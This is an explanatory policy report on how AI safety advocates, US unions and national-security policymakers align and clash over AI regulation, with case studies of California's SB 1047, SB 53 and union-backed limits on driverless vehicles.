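# AI safety advocates, unions and national-security policy in the United States

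## What safety advocates, unions and national-security officials want from AI policy

AI policy in the United States consists of the laws, agency rules and informal pressure that government uses to shape how companies build AI systems and how others use them. Three groups with different worries try to influence it. Safety advocates press for measures against catastrophic risk, meaning mass harm that could occur if people misuse advanced AI (for instance, to make weapons or attack computer networks) or if its makers lose control of it. Unions want to protect their members' jobs, pay and working conditions. National-security policymakers are the officials and legislators who judge AI by how it affects defence, intelligence and rivalry with China. They want to keep the American lead and avoid disasters, but they disagree about which goal should take priority when the two conflict.

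Safety advocates have neither the unions' membership nor the standing of defence officials, so they need partners for most of what they want. Both groups are plausible partners, but a measure that wins over one can put off the other.

### Safety advocates

AI law often distinguishes between developers, which build models, and deployers, such as employers or hospitals, which use them. Safety advocates focus mostly on developers, especially the few that train frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Statutes often define frontier models by the computing power used to train them.

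Encode is an advocacy group that has worked on state legislation. Its *Our values and priorities* lists preventing catastrophe, keeping children safe online and stopping AI from concentrating power in a few hands. Encode counts New York's RAISE Act, a frontier-model law, among its recent wins, along with Illinois's SB 315, which requires outside auditors to examine frontier developers' safety practices.

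Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), another advocacy group, wants more than this from Congress. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from mid-2026, sets out the group's minimum requirements for a federal law. The government, not developers, would set binding safety standards. Each developer would have to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release, publish the results, and add safeguards if the tests found any. Independent assessors would verify all this, but the government would do it until a private auditing industry exists. In serious cases, the authorities could restrict or pause a model under a procedure set in advance by law. ARI's *Our Priorities* also calls for a voluntary database of AI incidents, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and protection for employees of frontier companies who report dangers.

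The third group is the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research nonprofit, whose programme reads much more like a defence document. Its *Action Fund Policy Priorities* ask for stricter enforcement of export controls on AI chips, a registry of the most advanced chips, and hardware that disables a chip in an unauthorised country. In March 2026 the fund endorsed the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on AI chips. It argued for the bill entirely on national-security grounds, citing an estimate that smugglers had diverted some 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024. ARI also wants export controls on chips, as well as on model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), and better security at frontier laboratories so that foreign agents cannot steal the weights.

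ARI and the Action Fund propose little on jobs. ARI asks for better and faster labour-market data, and the Action Fund's priorities don't cover the subject. ARI also wants quicker permits for data centres, which puts it closer to the construction unions than to the left-wing politicians who want to pause building.

### Unions

The AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, has 65 member unions representing nearly 15 million workers. It wants rules for AI and has never called for ending it. Its main statement on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2025), sets out eight priorities and opens by describing a future in which "new technology makes work better and safer". The first priority is that employers should negotiate with unions before they bring in new technology and that, if jobs disappear anyway, workers should get advance notice, income support and retraining.

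The federation also has requests about automated management, the use of software to schedule, monitor, rate, discipline or dismiss people. It wants a person to review such decisions and workers to have a right of appeal. It also wants workers to know what data an employer collects about them, and employers to collect it only if workers opt in. For members in the creative industries, it wants developers to get consent and pay before training models on someone's work. It wants unions to have a voice in publicly funded research, and public agencies to negotiate with their workforce before adopting AI tools.

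The eight priorities do not include biological weapons or loss of control over a frontier model. Union leaders do sometimes sound like safety advocates. In the AFL-CIO's launch statement, Lorena Gonzalez, who heads California's union federation, called unregulated AI "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". But the programme she was launching deals with surveillance, dismissal and bargaining, so her phrase should not be read as a claim about extinction.

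ARI and the AFL-CIO do use many of the same words for their demands. The words mostly cover different things.

| Measure | ARI | AFL-CIO |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with making weapons | AI systems undergo tests before and during use for harm to workers and the public |
| Transparency | Developers publish evaluations and risk reports | Employers explain automated decisions and disclose what they monitor |
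| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees who develop frontier AI | Protection for any worker, public or private, who reports harm or misuse |
| Liability | Clear liability for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) | Financial penalties for AI companies and employers that harm workers |

One bill could contain both ARI's and the AFL-CIO's proposals, which is the practical case for a labour alliance, meaning cooperation between safety advocates and unions or the pro-union left. But ARI's proposals place duties on a handful of developers, while most of the AFL-CIO's place them on deployers, potentially every employer in the country. Including the AFL-CIO's proposals would therefore probably bring in many more opponents.

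The two sides agree most firmly on preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Federal law can bar states from setting stricter rules (ceiling preemption) or set a minimum that states may exceed (floor preemption). *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2025) reports that several unions lobbied against the state-law moratorium, a proposed federal ban on state AI regulation that the Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025. The Teamsters, who represent 1.3 million workers, many of them drivers, called the moratorium a "power grab by Big Tech". ARI opposes preemption until strong federal rules exist, and even then would limit it to a narrow set of frontier-safety functions.

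During 2026 the AFL-CIO's language became harsher while its requests hardly changed. Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026) reports an April speech in which Liz Shuler, the federation's president, described labour as "not anti-technology" but "anti-greed". She cited a survey of more than 1,200 workers in which 95 percent wanted a human to make decisions about hiring, firing and pay, 94 percent wanted to know if AI was monitoring them, and only 7 percent said their employer had disclosed such monitoring. The federation commissioned the survey for its own campaign, so the figures are better evidence of what it will campaign on than of how much workers care about AI compared with other issues. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* reports that in the same month Shuler stood beside Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont,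 and called the race to advance AI without guardrails "reckless and dangerous". A safety advocate could have said the same, but the phrase would irritate officials whose job is to win that race.

The AFL-CIO set its position on AI at its convention in Minneapolis in June 2026. According to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*, delegates easily passed a resolution telling politicians that they could stand with Big Tech's pursuit of profit or with working people, but not both. *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention*, by the North Shore AFL-CIO, a local labour council, places the AI demands within a wider resolution on manufacturing, trade and training. The demands are familiar: bargaining over technological change, limits on workplace surveillance, protection for creative work, and no replacement of workers without safeguards. In *AFL-CIO skeptical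 of government AI stake*, Mueller asked Shuler after the convention whether she would support a moratorium on building data centres, which is separate from the moratorium on state laws. She said no. She planned to work through state legislatures, since she expected little from Washington "with the tech bros in charge of the White House", and to make AI a leading issue in the midterm and presidential elections.

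The federation's members have different interests despite its common line. Hsu and Martin (2026), in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*, report that construction unions already profit from the data-centre boom, while others concentrate on protections. The American Federation of Teachers has partnered with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which Mills Rodrigo says are putting $23 million over five years into AI training for teachers. The Teamsters have fought for laws to keep a human driver in self-driving trucks. *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), a resolution for the August convention of the public employees' union AFSCME, complains that officials short of money use AI as an excuse to cut services and jobs. Arria (2026), in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, also describes a split between leaders who embrace the technology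 and rank-and-file workers who object. Advocates who want labour as an ally therefore have to consider each union's position on each bill.

### National-security policymakers

Security policymakers' requests fall roughly under two aims, preventing China from obtaining American AI and getting Americans to adopt it quickly. These policymakers have no federation or common list of demands.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, holds a strong version of the first aim. According to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, one of his bills would ban trade in AI technology with China and American investment in Chinese AI. Hawley and like-minded conservatives also clashed with the Trump administration over sales of chips made by Nvidia, the leading American supplier, because they believe the sales help a rival catch up. Theft of finished models is a newer concern. *Scaling Securely*, from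 the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites a proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, as well as White House and congressional action against distillation attacks, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of a better one.

The second aim, fast adoption by the armed forces and intelligence agencies, rests on the view that a military that is slow to use AI will lose to a faster one. This aim is compatible with caution. In his October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI, President Biden told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and also assigned a government institute to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

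Some officials fear an AI accident as well as Chinese progress, but it is hard to document how much weight they give each. The most telling episode came in June 2026, when, according to ARI, the Trump administration effectively restricted deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. These steps suggest that the administration cared about more than speed, but ARI gives no motive, and worry about hackers or foreign theft would explain them as well as worry about loss of control. President Trump has also signed Executive Order 14409, which has both "innovation" and "security" in its title. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* calls the order a significant shift in the federal approach.

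Yusuf Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, told The Daily Signal that the country needs transparency and accountability from technology companies but must not regulate so much that it loses to China. Safety advocates can work with someone who holds that view. Whether they can still do so while allied with a union depends partly on how much of the argument is about jobs.

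### Leicht on jobs and the advocates' three options

In *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, an essay of 10 February 2025, the AI politics analyst Anton Leicht predicted that jobs would become a very large part of AI policy. OpenAI had just released two early AI agents, Operator and Deep Research. Leicht gave three reasons why job losses could dominate. First, people notice unemployment, in the news and among those they know, and AI would spread it across regions and sectors instead of confining it to one that the rest of the country could ignore. Second, people vote on it. Third, politicians are used to promising to protect jobs, so they could reuse old policies such as negotiated job guarantees, oversight requirements that slow adoption, and bans on automating certain tasks. They could also withdraw the permits, energy projects and public-private partnerships that help AI companies grow.

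Leicht expected the first question at every press conference on AI to be about jobs, "and not China or safety". Events since then, including the AFL-CIO's election plans, suggest that attention is moving toward jobs. But Illinois passed its audit law and the White House held back two developers' models while the argument over jobs intensified, so safety does not appear to have dropped off the agenda.

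He saw three courses open to safety advocates. One was to ally with the workers and firms that AI threatens, whom he called incumbents. Some advocates already want slower development, to give safety research time to catch up, and they might join a popular backlash and get their proposals into its platform. He thought this course risked making it much harder to persuade officials who favour the technology to support safety measures.

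Safety advocates could instead ally with the disruptors, the people who promote AI. This alliance is plausible because many safety advocates also believe that AI could bring enormous benefits, and they disagree with its promoters mainly about how easily things could go wrong. The promoters also had influence with the new administration. But if a backlash then removed them from office, it could defeat the safety agenda too.

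The remaining option was for advocates to join no camp and offer technical proposals to whoever would listen. Leicht thought this could fail for a different reason. Several of their proposals, such as slowing development or making concessions in foreign policy, require large sacrifices, and no politician will make those for a measure that does nothing for his own side. The strategy is also easy to undermine. If a few organisations take sides for a short-term gain, opponents can cite them as proof that the whole field is partisan.

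Leicht did not choose among the three courses in the essay, though he has since argued against building a mass movement for AI safety. *The Left Should Start Taking AI Capabilities Seriously*, a post from a left-wing newsletter on AI governance, takes the opposite view of the first course, arguing that the safety movement underrates the organised left as a partner in slowing frontier development. The post describes itself as persuasive writing for left-wing organisers.

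National-security policymakers do not fit neatly into his scheme, because they are not simply disruptors. Hawley, for example, wants to restrict the chip sales that much of the industry wants to expand, and he has sponsored a bill with Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, to make the Labor Department collect data on layoffs due to AI. An alliance with labour could badly hurt advocates' relations with one security-minded politician without affecting their relations with another.

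### Three costs of a labour alliance

A labour alliance can hurt safety advocates with security officials in three ways: policy conflict, harm by association and crowding out. This report introduces these categories to compare cases, and none of the people or organisations above uses them.

A measure that one partner wants can work against what another wants. The AFL-CIO, for example, holds that no federal, state or local agency should introduce new AI tools that affect work without negotiating with its workforce and unions, starting early in development. Safety advocates might endorse all of the AFL-CIO's priorities in return for union support on model testing. If Congress then wrote the negotiation rule into law without an exemption for defence, a Pentagon office would have to bargain before its civilian staff could use new AI software to plan maintenance or sort intelligence reports. The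 official in charge might have no objection to testing frontier models but still oppose the package, because it would slow adoption that he regards as urgent. Shuler rejects what she calls the "false choice" between competitiveness and workers' rights, and early consultation might well produce better tools, but it would still take time. An exemption would remove most of this conflict, but the unions that represent the staff would lose the guarantee of negotiation there.

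Safety advocates can lose support from one audience because that audience distrusts their allies. This can happen even if nothing in their bill is objectionable, when politicians or the public see the coalition as left-wing whatever it proposes. Leicht's example is California's SB 1047, a 2024 frontier-model safety bill for which safety advocates sought the support of SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union. He argued that such an alliance makes it harder to present safety as part of a pro-technology programme to someone like David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI. The argument is plausible, but it is a forecast, and Leicht does not report that Sacks turned anyone away over the actors. There is also some evidence against it from Tim Estes, a technology entrepreneur, who told The Daily Signal that the populist, pro-family and national-security wings of Trump's coalition were allied on AI against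 those who want to accelerate it, and that protecting blue-collar jobs was a main populist aim. He put the three wings at over 80 percent of Trump's base but gave no source. If he is even roughly right about the alliance, concern for jobs does not by itself mark an advocate as left-wing, although an appearance with Sanders might.

Crowding out happens when a more popular concern takes the attention and legislative time that catastrophic risk would need. An early instance was the Stargate press conference in January 2025, where OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced $500 billion of investment in computing. Their executives spoke of transforming science and productivity, but Leicht recounts that journalists repeatedly asked about jobs. Similarly, if advocates and a union met a legislator to discuss tests for biological weapons, the legislator might spend the whole half-hour asking how many people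 in the district will be out of work. A security official with a narrow interest in weapons or chip smuggling might reasonably prefer to meet the advocates without the union. The grievances that Axios lists from the AFL-CIO's own convention included surveillance pricing, "bossware", digital replicas and discriminatory algorithms, but not catastrophic risk. Keeping away from unions would not prevent crowding out, however, since the reporters at the Stargate event asked about jobs without any alliance with safety groups.

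## California's SB 1047 and the actors' union, 2024

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024, and the legislature passed it in late August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In the three weeks before the veto, SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, and more than a hundred Hollywood figures campaigned for the bill, although it contained nothing about acting jobs. Leicht thought this alliance would hurt safety advocates' standing with supporters of the technology.

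### What the bill required

According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the bill applied to models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 computing operations to train. It also covered anyone who spent $10 million or more modifying such a model. No known model had used that much computing when the journalist Garrison Lovely described the bill that August in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (2024). The bill applied to developers that did business in California, as all the leading ones did, even if they had their headquarters elsewhere.

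*Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024) describes the bill's final text. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against cyberattack, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm" or materially help someone to cause one, and add safeguards. Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or something comparable. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer every year. The bill also protected employees who told the state about violations or serious dangers. AGORA, a database of AI laws, adds in its entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* that developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident.

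The bill's central requirement was that developers take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, a standard similar to the one in ordinary negligence cases. If someone used a covered model to shut down a regional power grid, the attorney general could sue the developer, and a court would consider, among other things, how the developer's safety plan compared with those of its competitors. An earlier draft had required "reasonable assurance" that no such harm would follow. Wiener softened this and several other provisions in August, after Anthropic asked for changes. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

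All these duties fell on developers, except a rule that operators of large computing clusters must check who their customers are. Employers that only used AI had no new obligations, so the bill gave unions nothing on bargaining, monitoring or dismissal.

### The sponsors and the public computing cluster

In California, a bill's sponsors are often outside groups that help write and promote it. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety, the youth-led group Encode Justice (now Encode), and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit that wants AI to benefit people broadly. In his political history of the bill on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander credits Economic Security Project Action with the idea for CalCompute, a state-owned computing cluster. Academics and others could use it to train socially useful models without asking venture capitalists for money.

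CalCompute had little to do with preventing catastrophes. Alexander says it was included because "someone made some kind of deal" to combine the progressive group's wish list with the safety advocates'. He relied on anonymous supporters of the bill and sounds unsure of the details, but the deal must have come early. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, already describes the cluster alongside the safety rules. The drafters also gave CalCompute a safety purpose. In an early version of the bill, the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, the cluster's primary focus was research into the safe deployment of large models, along with "equitable innovation".

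The safety advocates seem to have given up very little in this bargain. A group of trade associations and free-market think tanks asked Newsom for a veto in a letter, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*. They regretted that CalCompute, the progressive group's part of the bill, had shrunk to a feasibility study, and they objected to the rest.

Economic Security Project Action's interest in the bill also went beyond the cluster. Teri Olle, who directed its California branch, told Lovely that the people deciding how safe AI should be could "fit in a minivan". She saw the bill as a question of who sets the standards, and many union leaders share that concern about corporate power.

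### How the actors came to back the bill

Variety reports that SAG-AFTRA took no part in the debate while the bill was in the legislature. The union wrote to Newsom on 9 September, after both houses had voted. Until then it had supported only AI bills that concerned its own industry. Other Hollywood unions stayed out altogether, but some unions outside Hollywood got involved. The bill's sponsors list the service employees' union SEIU, the food workers' union UFCW, the Iron Workers and California's labour federation among their supporters in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The Iron Workers supported safety rules even though they belong to the building trades (the construction unions), which have a stake in the data-centre boom.

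According to The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024), the actors' letter mentioned the disasters that developers would have to guard against, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure and the development of biological weapons. But its evidence that AI was dangerous was its members' experience of fake pornographic images and stolen likenesses, neither of which SB 1047 would have addressed. The union called the bill a "measured first step" towards protecting its members and the public.

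An open letter with more than 125 signatures followed on 24 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024) names actors, directors, producers and a songwriter among the signatories. SAG-AFTRA's president, Fran Drescher, and its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, signed too. This letter argued much more directly from catastrophic risk. The signatories thanked Newsom for signing two bills on digital replicas of performers the week before, then said that SB 1047 was about "protecting everyone", not artists. They cited a statement by more than 110 current and former employees of AI companies, who feared that powerful models could soon make biological weapons easier to obtain. They also reminded Newsom that they had voted for him.

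Alexander thought the union's letter read as if its writers would support almost any bill against AI, while the open letter showed a more specific interest in existential risk. The letters do differ in this way, but he overstates the difference, since the union's letter described cyberattacks and biological weapons. The union's general counsel, Jeffrey Bennett, also gave Variety a reason specific to the bill, saying he liked that it targeted only very expensive systems capable of causing harm on a mass scale.

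Accounts of how the celebrities became involved differ. The policy analyst Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, wrote that Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred union members. The sponsors did seek famous supporters, and their campaign page, *Help spread the word!*, offered influencers talking points and draft video scripts. But an anonymous person in touch with the celebrities told The Verge, for its article *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill*, that one of the signatories had written the open letter and that many had read the whole bill. Both accounts could be true, because a group can recruit someone who then becomes sincerely interested.

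The signatories' beliefs varied a good deal. Sean Astin, an actor on the union's national board, sent Newsom his own detailed letter arguing that no other bill dealt with the largest models. In a video supporting the bill, the comedian Adam Conover dismissed much of the talk of a "robot uprising" as marketing, but he thought the billionaires running the industry were creating real risks.

The actors brought publicity, but some of it focused on a different issue. In *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill*, Crimmins wrote in the Daily Dot that the bill "would further limit deepfakes", which it would not. This is a small example of crowding out, because a familiar worry displaced an unfamiliar one even in an article about SB 1047. Newsom could also please the actors without accepting the part of the programme the safety advocates cared about. He signed the replica bills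 at the union's headquarters, then AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. NAVA (2024), an association of voice actors, had published a letter asking him to sign both AB 2013 and SB 1047. According to the person who spoke to The Verge, some of the celebrities felt that Newsom had "played them".

### The votes, the poll and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The Assembly passed the amended version on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to it the next day. Astral Codex Ten gives these votes as 49–15 and 29–9. The Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives 48–16 and 30–9, and the roll call on FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, also lists 48 Assembly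 members in favour. Either Assembly total was short of the 54 votes needed to override a veto, and California's legislature has not overridden one since 1979.

Polls suggested that the public supported the bill. Opponents first published a poll whose question Alexander mockingly paraphrased as asking whether people supported a horrible bill that would devastate innovation. People from both sides then agreed on a fairer wording, and Californians favoured the bill by 62 percent to 25, with strong support among both Democrats and Republicans. The sponsors preferred to cite a different poll, which found support from 77 percent of California voters. The 62 percent figure is better because opponents had helped to write the question. It does not measure how many people would have changed their vote over the issue, which probably mattered more to a governor.

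Newsom told the Los Angeles Times in mid-September that he was undecided on the bill and that his decision could depend on whoever had called him last. His other remarks that week suggested more doubt about it. He said he wanted California to keep its dominance in AI, worried about a "chilling effect" on open-source developers, and distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones.

Newsom gave different reasons in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He argued that the bill chose which models to regulate by their cost and computing power, not by the danger they posed. He said smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones, or more so, and the bill could give the public a false sense of security. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he also objected that the bill ignored where a system was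 used, for example in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards even to a large system's basic functions.

Alexander found these reasons insincere. Opponents had spent months demanding that the bill exempt small models, and he knew of nobody who wanted it vetoed for doing so. He suspected that wealthy donors had swayed the governor, though he had no direct evidence. Rozenshtein, a law professor sceptical of the bill, also found the veto message extremely puzzling.

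Newsom's point about thresholds still has some merit. OpenAI had released its o1 models two weeks earlier. These models use more computing power to reason before they answer, so they can improve without a larger training run. In the discussion with Rozenshtein and colleagues, Ball noted that o1 led the benchmarks but did not appear to cross the bill's threshold.

Newsom's veto message doesn't show that the alliance with actors harmed the bill. Elon Musk, who has often opposed unions, also supported SB 1047. Most of the bill's opponents objected to liability, the effect on open-source models and the risk to California's industry, and would have done so regardless of who supported it.

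### Should advocates have joined a broader coalition?

After the veto, some supporters warned the industry that it had rejected the mildest bill it would ever see, and that people much more hostile to technology would write the next one. Rob Wiblin is a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, which is associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has produced many AI safety advocates. He asked on X whether those worried about extinction should join a "popular front" whose bill would combine SB 1047 with measures on the concerns of unions, actors and AI-ethics groups, which work on present harms such as discrimination. A few months later, Leicht described the same course as an alliance with the workers and firms that AI threatens.

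Ball answered in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, a post on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. A popular front worried him partly because he thought it might well succeed. In his experience, safety advocates were mostly optimistic about technology and wary of heavy state intervention. If they joined forces with people who simply disliked AI, AI safety could become "just another generic left-wing cause". He said the actors were an early sign of this, because some of them supported SB 1047 while dismissing the risks it addressed.

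Ball also objected to the laws such a coalition would probably pass. Unions and ethics groups mostly want rules on how businesses use AI. He feared that a government that began by regulating high-stakes uses would end up demanding paperwork for nearly everything, and pointed out that California already required prospective contractors to document their use of generative AI. He suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller bills on audits of frontier models, whistleblower protection and transparency, and expected at least one to succeed if advocates made a serious effort.

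Alexander replied that advocates had already compromised by repeatedly weakening SB 1047, and that in his view the industry had ignored the concessions and misrepresented the bill anyway. He thought Ball should have to show that anyone who had opposed SB 1047 would accept something slightly weaker. He also argued that advocates could work with the left without agreeing about everything, just as the Western Allies had fought alongside the Soviet Union without becoming communists. He thought advocates should see what Ball and the socialists each had to offer and take the better deal.

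Ball and Alexander disagreed about the facts as well as the strategy. Ball said that Wiener and the sponsors had been unwilling to change the core of the bill until very late, while Alexander remembered repeated concessions. The August amendments support each of them in part. They came late, but they won over Anthropic and Samuel Hammond, a think-tank fellow who had opposed the bill. They did not win over the largest companies or the governor.

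Alexander had once assumed that the left would never accept safety advocates as allies, but two socialist magazines changed his mind. He quoted a *Jacobin* article that described trade-offs between immediate harms and existential risk but concluded that the real contest was "capitalism versus humanity". The article is weaker evidence than it looks, because its author, Garrison Lovely, is himself an effective altruist and one of the movement's few committed socialists, as Alexander acknowledged in a footnote. It was also a cover story from January 2024, a month before Wiener introduced SB 1047, so it cannot be a reaction to the bill. It shows that *Jacobin* was willing to publish the argument, and Alexander claimed little more than that.

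*Current Affairs* is a stronger example for Alexander. Its editor, Nathan Robinson, had clashed with him before and had regarded most claims about AI as hype. After using the systems himself, Robinson changed his mind and began to worry about engineered viruses, cyberattacks and military AI. The magazine supported safety legislation in an article called *Surely AI Safety Legislation Is A No-Brainer*. Alexander guessed that the fight over SB 1047 had also helped, because it showed that safety advocates would oppose technology companies, which the left had doubted. But his only examples were two magazines, neither of which represents a union or a bloc of legislators.

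### SB 53, the narrower law of 2025

Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Like SB 1047, the new law focuses on frontier developers, who must publish their safety plans and follow them, report serious incidents to the state and respect protections for whistleblowers. It also kept CalCompute, as a plan for the state to develop. It dropped the annual audits, the requirement to be able to shut a model down and the general duty of reasonable care, so the state does not decide how much care is enough.

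Encode and the California branch of Economic Security Project Action sponsored the bill again, this time with a newer group, the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed it. StateScoop reports that a coalition of advocacy groups also urged Newsom to sign. The signatories, including Tech Oversight California and the Center for Digital Democracy, argued that regulators had failed to act when social media emerged. These groups look more like the broad coalition that worried Ball than like his community of technology optimists, but the bill they supported stayed narrow.

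It is unclear whether unions mattered to SB 53. SAG-AFTRA was pursuing bills much closer to its members' interests that year. It sponsored AB 412, on developers' use of copyrighted material (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’* reports that the union thanked Newsom in October for a law on performers' likenesses. By then its president was Sean Astin, who had argued carefully for SB 1047. The union may also have supported SB 53, but the law's passage is poor evidence that advocates needed organised labour.

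Ball's advice on legislation looks good in hindsight. SB 53 contained two of the three measures he had proposed, transparency and whistleblower protection, and Governor Newsom signed it after vetoing the larger bill. Alexander had asked who would accept something weaker, and Newsom did. But by then an expert group that Newsom set up after the veto had produced recommendations, the models had become more capable, and Congress had still passed no frontier-model law, so a narrow bill might have failed in 2024.

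Alexander correctly predicted a policy victory the next year or soon afterwards. The supporters who promised the industry a much harsher bill were wrong, at least about SB 53. Ball's warning that safety would become a left-wing cause has not been tested in California, because nobody put Wiblin's omnibus bill before the legislature. Ball and Wiblin both wrote as if gaining allies' support would mean accepting their demands, but in 2024 the unions endorsed SB 1047 without getting any provision on work in return.

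### What national-security officials made of it

National security came up often in the fight over SB 1047, though the fight offers little evidence about national-security officials. Lovely reports that OpenAI told Wiener serious AI risks were national-security matters and therefore belonged to the federal government. Other opponents warned that the bill would hand the American lead to China. Ball thought the federal government had a legitimate interest because a California law covering every leading developer would in effect be national policy.

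Most of the federal politicians who intervened were Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren. All three represent districts in or around Silicon Valley, and they spoke mostly about innovation and leaving the matter to Congress. Ball knew of no federal policymaker who had publicly supported the bill. Rozenshtein mentioned another commentator's impression that White House AI staff took safety more seriously than Democrats in Congress did, but he named no official who had endorsed SB 1047.

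The actors' union did not cause this opposition. Lofgren and seven other California Democrats asked for a veto in mid-August, more than three weeks before SAG-AFTRA wrote to Newsom, and Pelosi's statement also came before the union's letter. Nothing in the public debate shows that any defence or intelligence official thought less of safety advocates because of Hollywood's involvement.

In the part of his veto message that Hyperdimensional quotes, Newsom disagreed with those who saw no role for California in regulating AI's "potential national security implications", and said that a California-only approach might be justified. He still vetoed the bill. As governor, he had a technology industry to keep in the state, Hollywood supporters to satisfy and no responsibility for the armed forces, so a Pentagon official would have weighed the bill and its allies quite differently.

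## Laws and contracts that limit automation at work

The unions that endorsed SB 1047 did not ask for workplace provisions in return. When unions draft their own measures, they seek more, including limits on which tasks an employer may automate. Safety advocates who seek an alliance with labour may be asked to support such limits. The Teamsters have campaigned for laws that would require a person in every driverless vehicle, East Coast dockworkers have a contract that rules out full automation, and California's labour federation has won a law on the use of software to dismiss workers.

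### A human operator in every vehicle

The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.3669* would bar an autonomous vehicle from carrying passengers or goods unless a "human safety operator" was physically present and able to monitor it, take over and shut it off. The bill sets no minimum weight, so it covers taxis as well as trucks. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces* describes the effect as a ban on truly driverless rides.

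Companies that run the vehicles would bear most of the cost, because they would have to pay for both an operator and the technology meant to replace one. Some passengers would also lose out. Boston 25 News' *Rideshare union speaks out against autonomous vehicles in Cambridge* (2026) reports that the city's disability coordinator called driverless cars "a key to independence" for people whose disabilities affect their ability to drive, and said that human rideshare drivers sometimes discriminate against them.

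The Teamsters argue from safety as well as economics. At a rally for a Massachusetts bill to require human control in driverless cars, a Teamsters officer told the Worcester Business Journal that the vehicles were far from able to make the split-second, common-sense decisions that safe driving needs. Union members in Cambridge complained that Waymo's cars had driven through crime scenes and obstructed ambulances. The state police association supports the bill, according to the Revere Journal's *Mass. Teamsters push bill to require human control in driverless cars* (2025). Waymo and its allies reply that their vehicles have fewer and milder collisions.

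Crash data could in principle settle that disagreement, but probably not the larger dispute over jobs. In a Teamsters (2025) statement, Tom Mari, who leads the union's Boston local, said that companies invest in the technology only to get rich "by destroying the livelihoods of millions of workers". Peter Finn, a Teamsters vice president, told Mills Rodrigo that the union accepts technology that improves work or creates jobs, and fights technology that only cuts labour costs without sharing the gains. By that standard, the union would oppose even a perfectly safe driverless truck.

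The bill has very little to do with catastrophic risk, although having an operator who can shut off a vehicle resembles SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down a model. A faulty driving system endangers the people near it, and someone sitting in a truck can't affect whether a frontier model helps a stranger make a weapon. The closest connection would be a cyberattack on a whole fleet, when a person in each vehicle could be very useful, but the Teamsters have mostly talked about jobs, collisions and emergency vehicles.

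California's legislature twice passed a similar rule for vehicles weighing 10,000 pounds or more. According to FleetOwner, both bills would have required a human operator until at least 2030. Newsom vetoed the first in 2023, calling it unnecessary because the state could already regulate such vehicles. StateScoop noted that the motor vehicles department was keeping heavy driverless trucks off the roads. Transport Topics' *California Gov. Newsom Again Vetoes Autonomous Truck Bill* reports that the 2024 version passed the Assembly 70 to 1. Newsom vetoed it two days before he vetoed SB 1047.

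California's governor explained his veto by saying that the state need not choose between protecting workers and leading in technology, which he called a "false binary", as quoted in Overdrive's *California governor again spikes driverless truck ban*. Shuler of the AFL-CIO rejects the same choice in almost the same words, but she does so to argue for labour's rules, while he was defending his veto of one.

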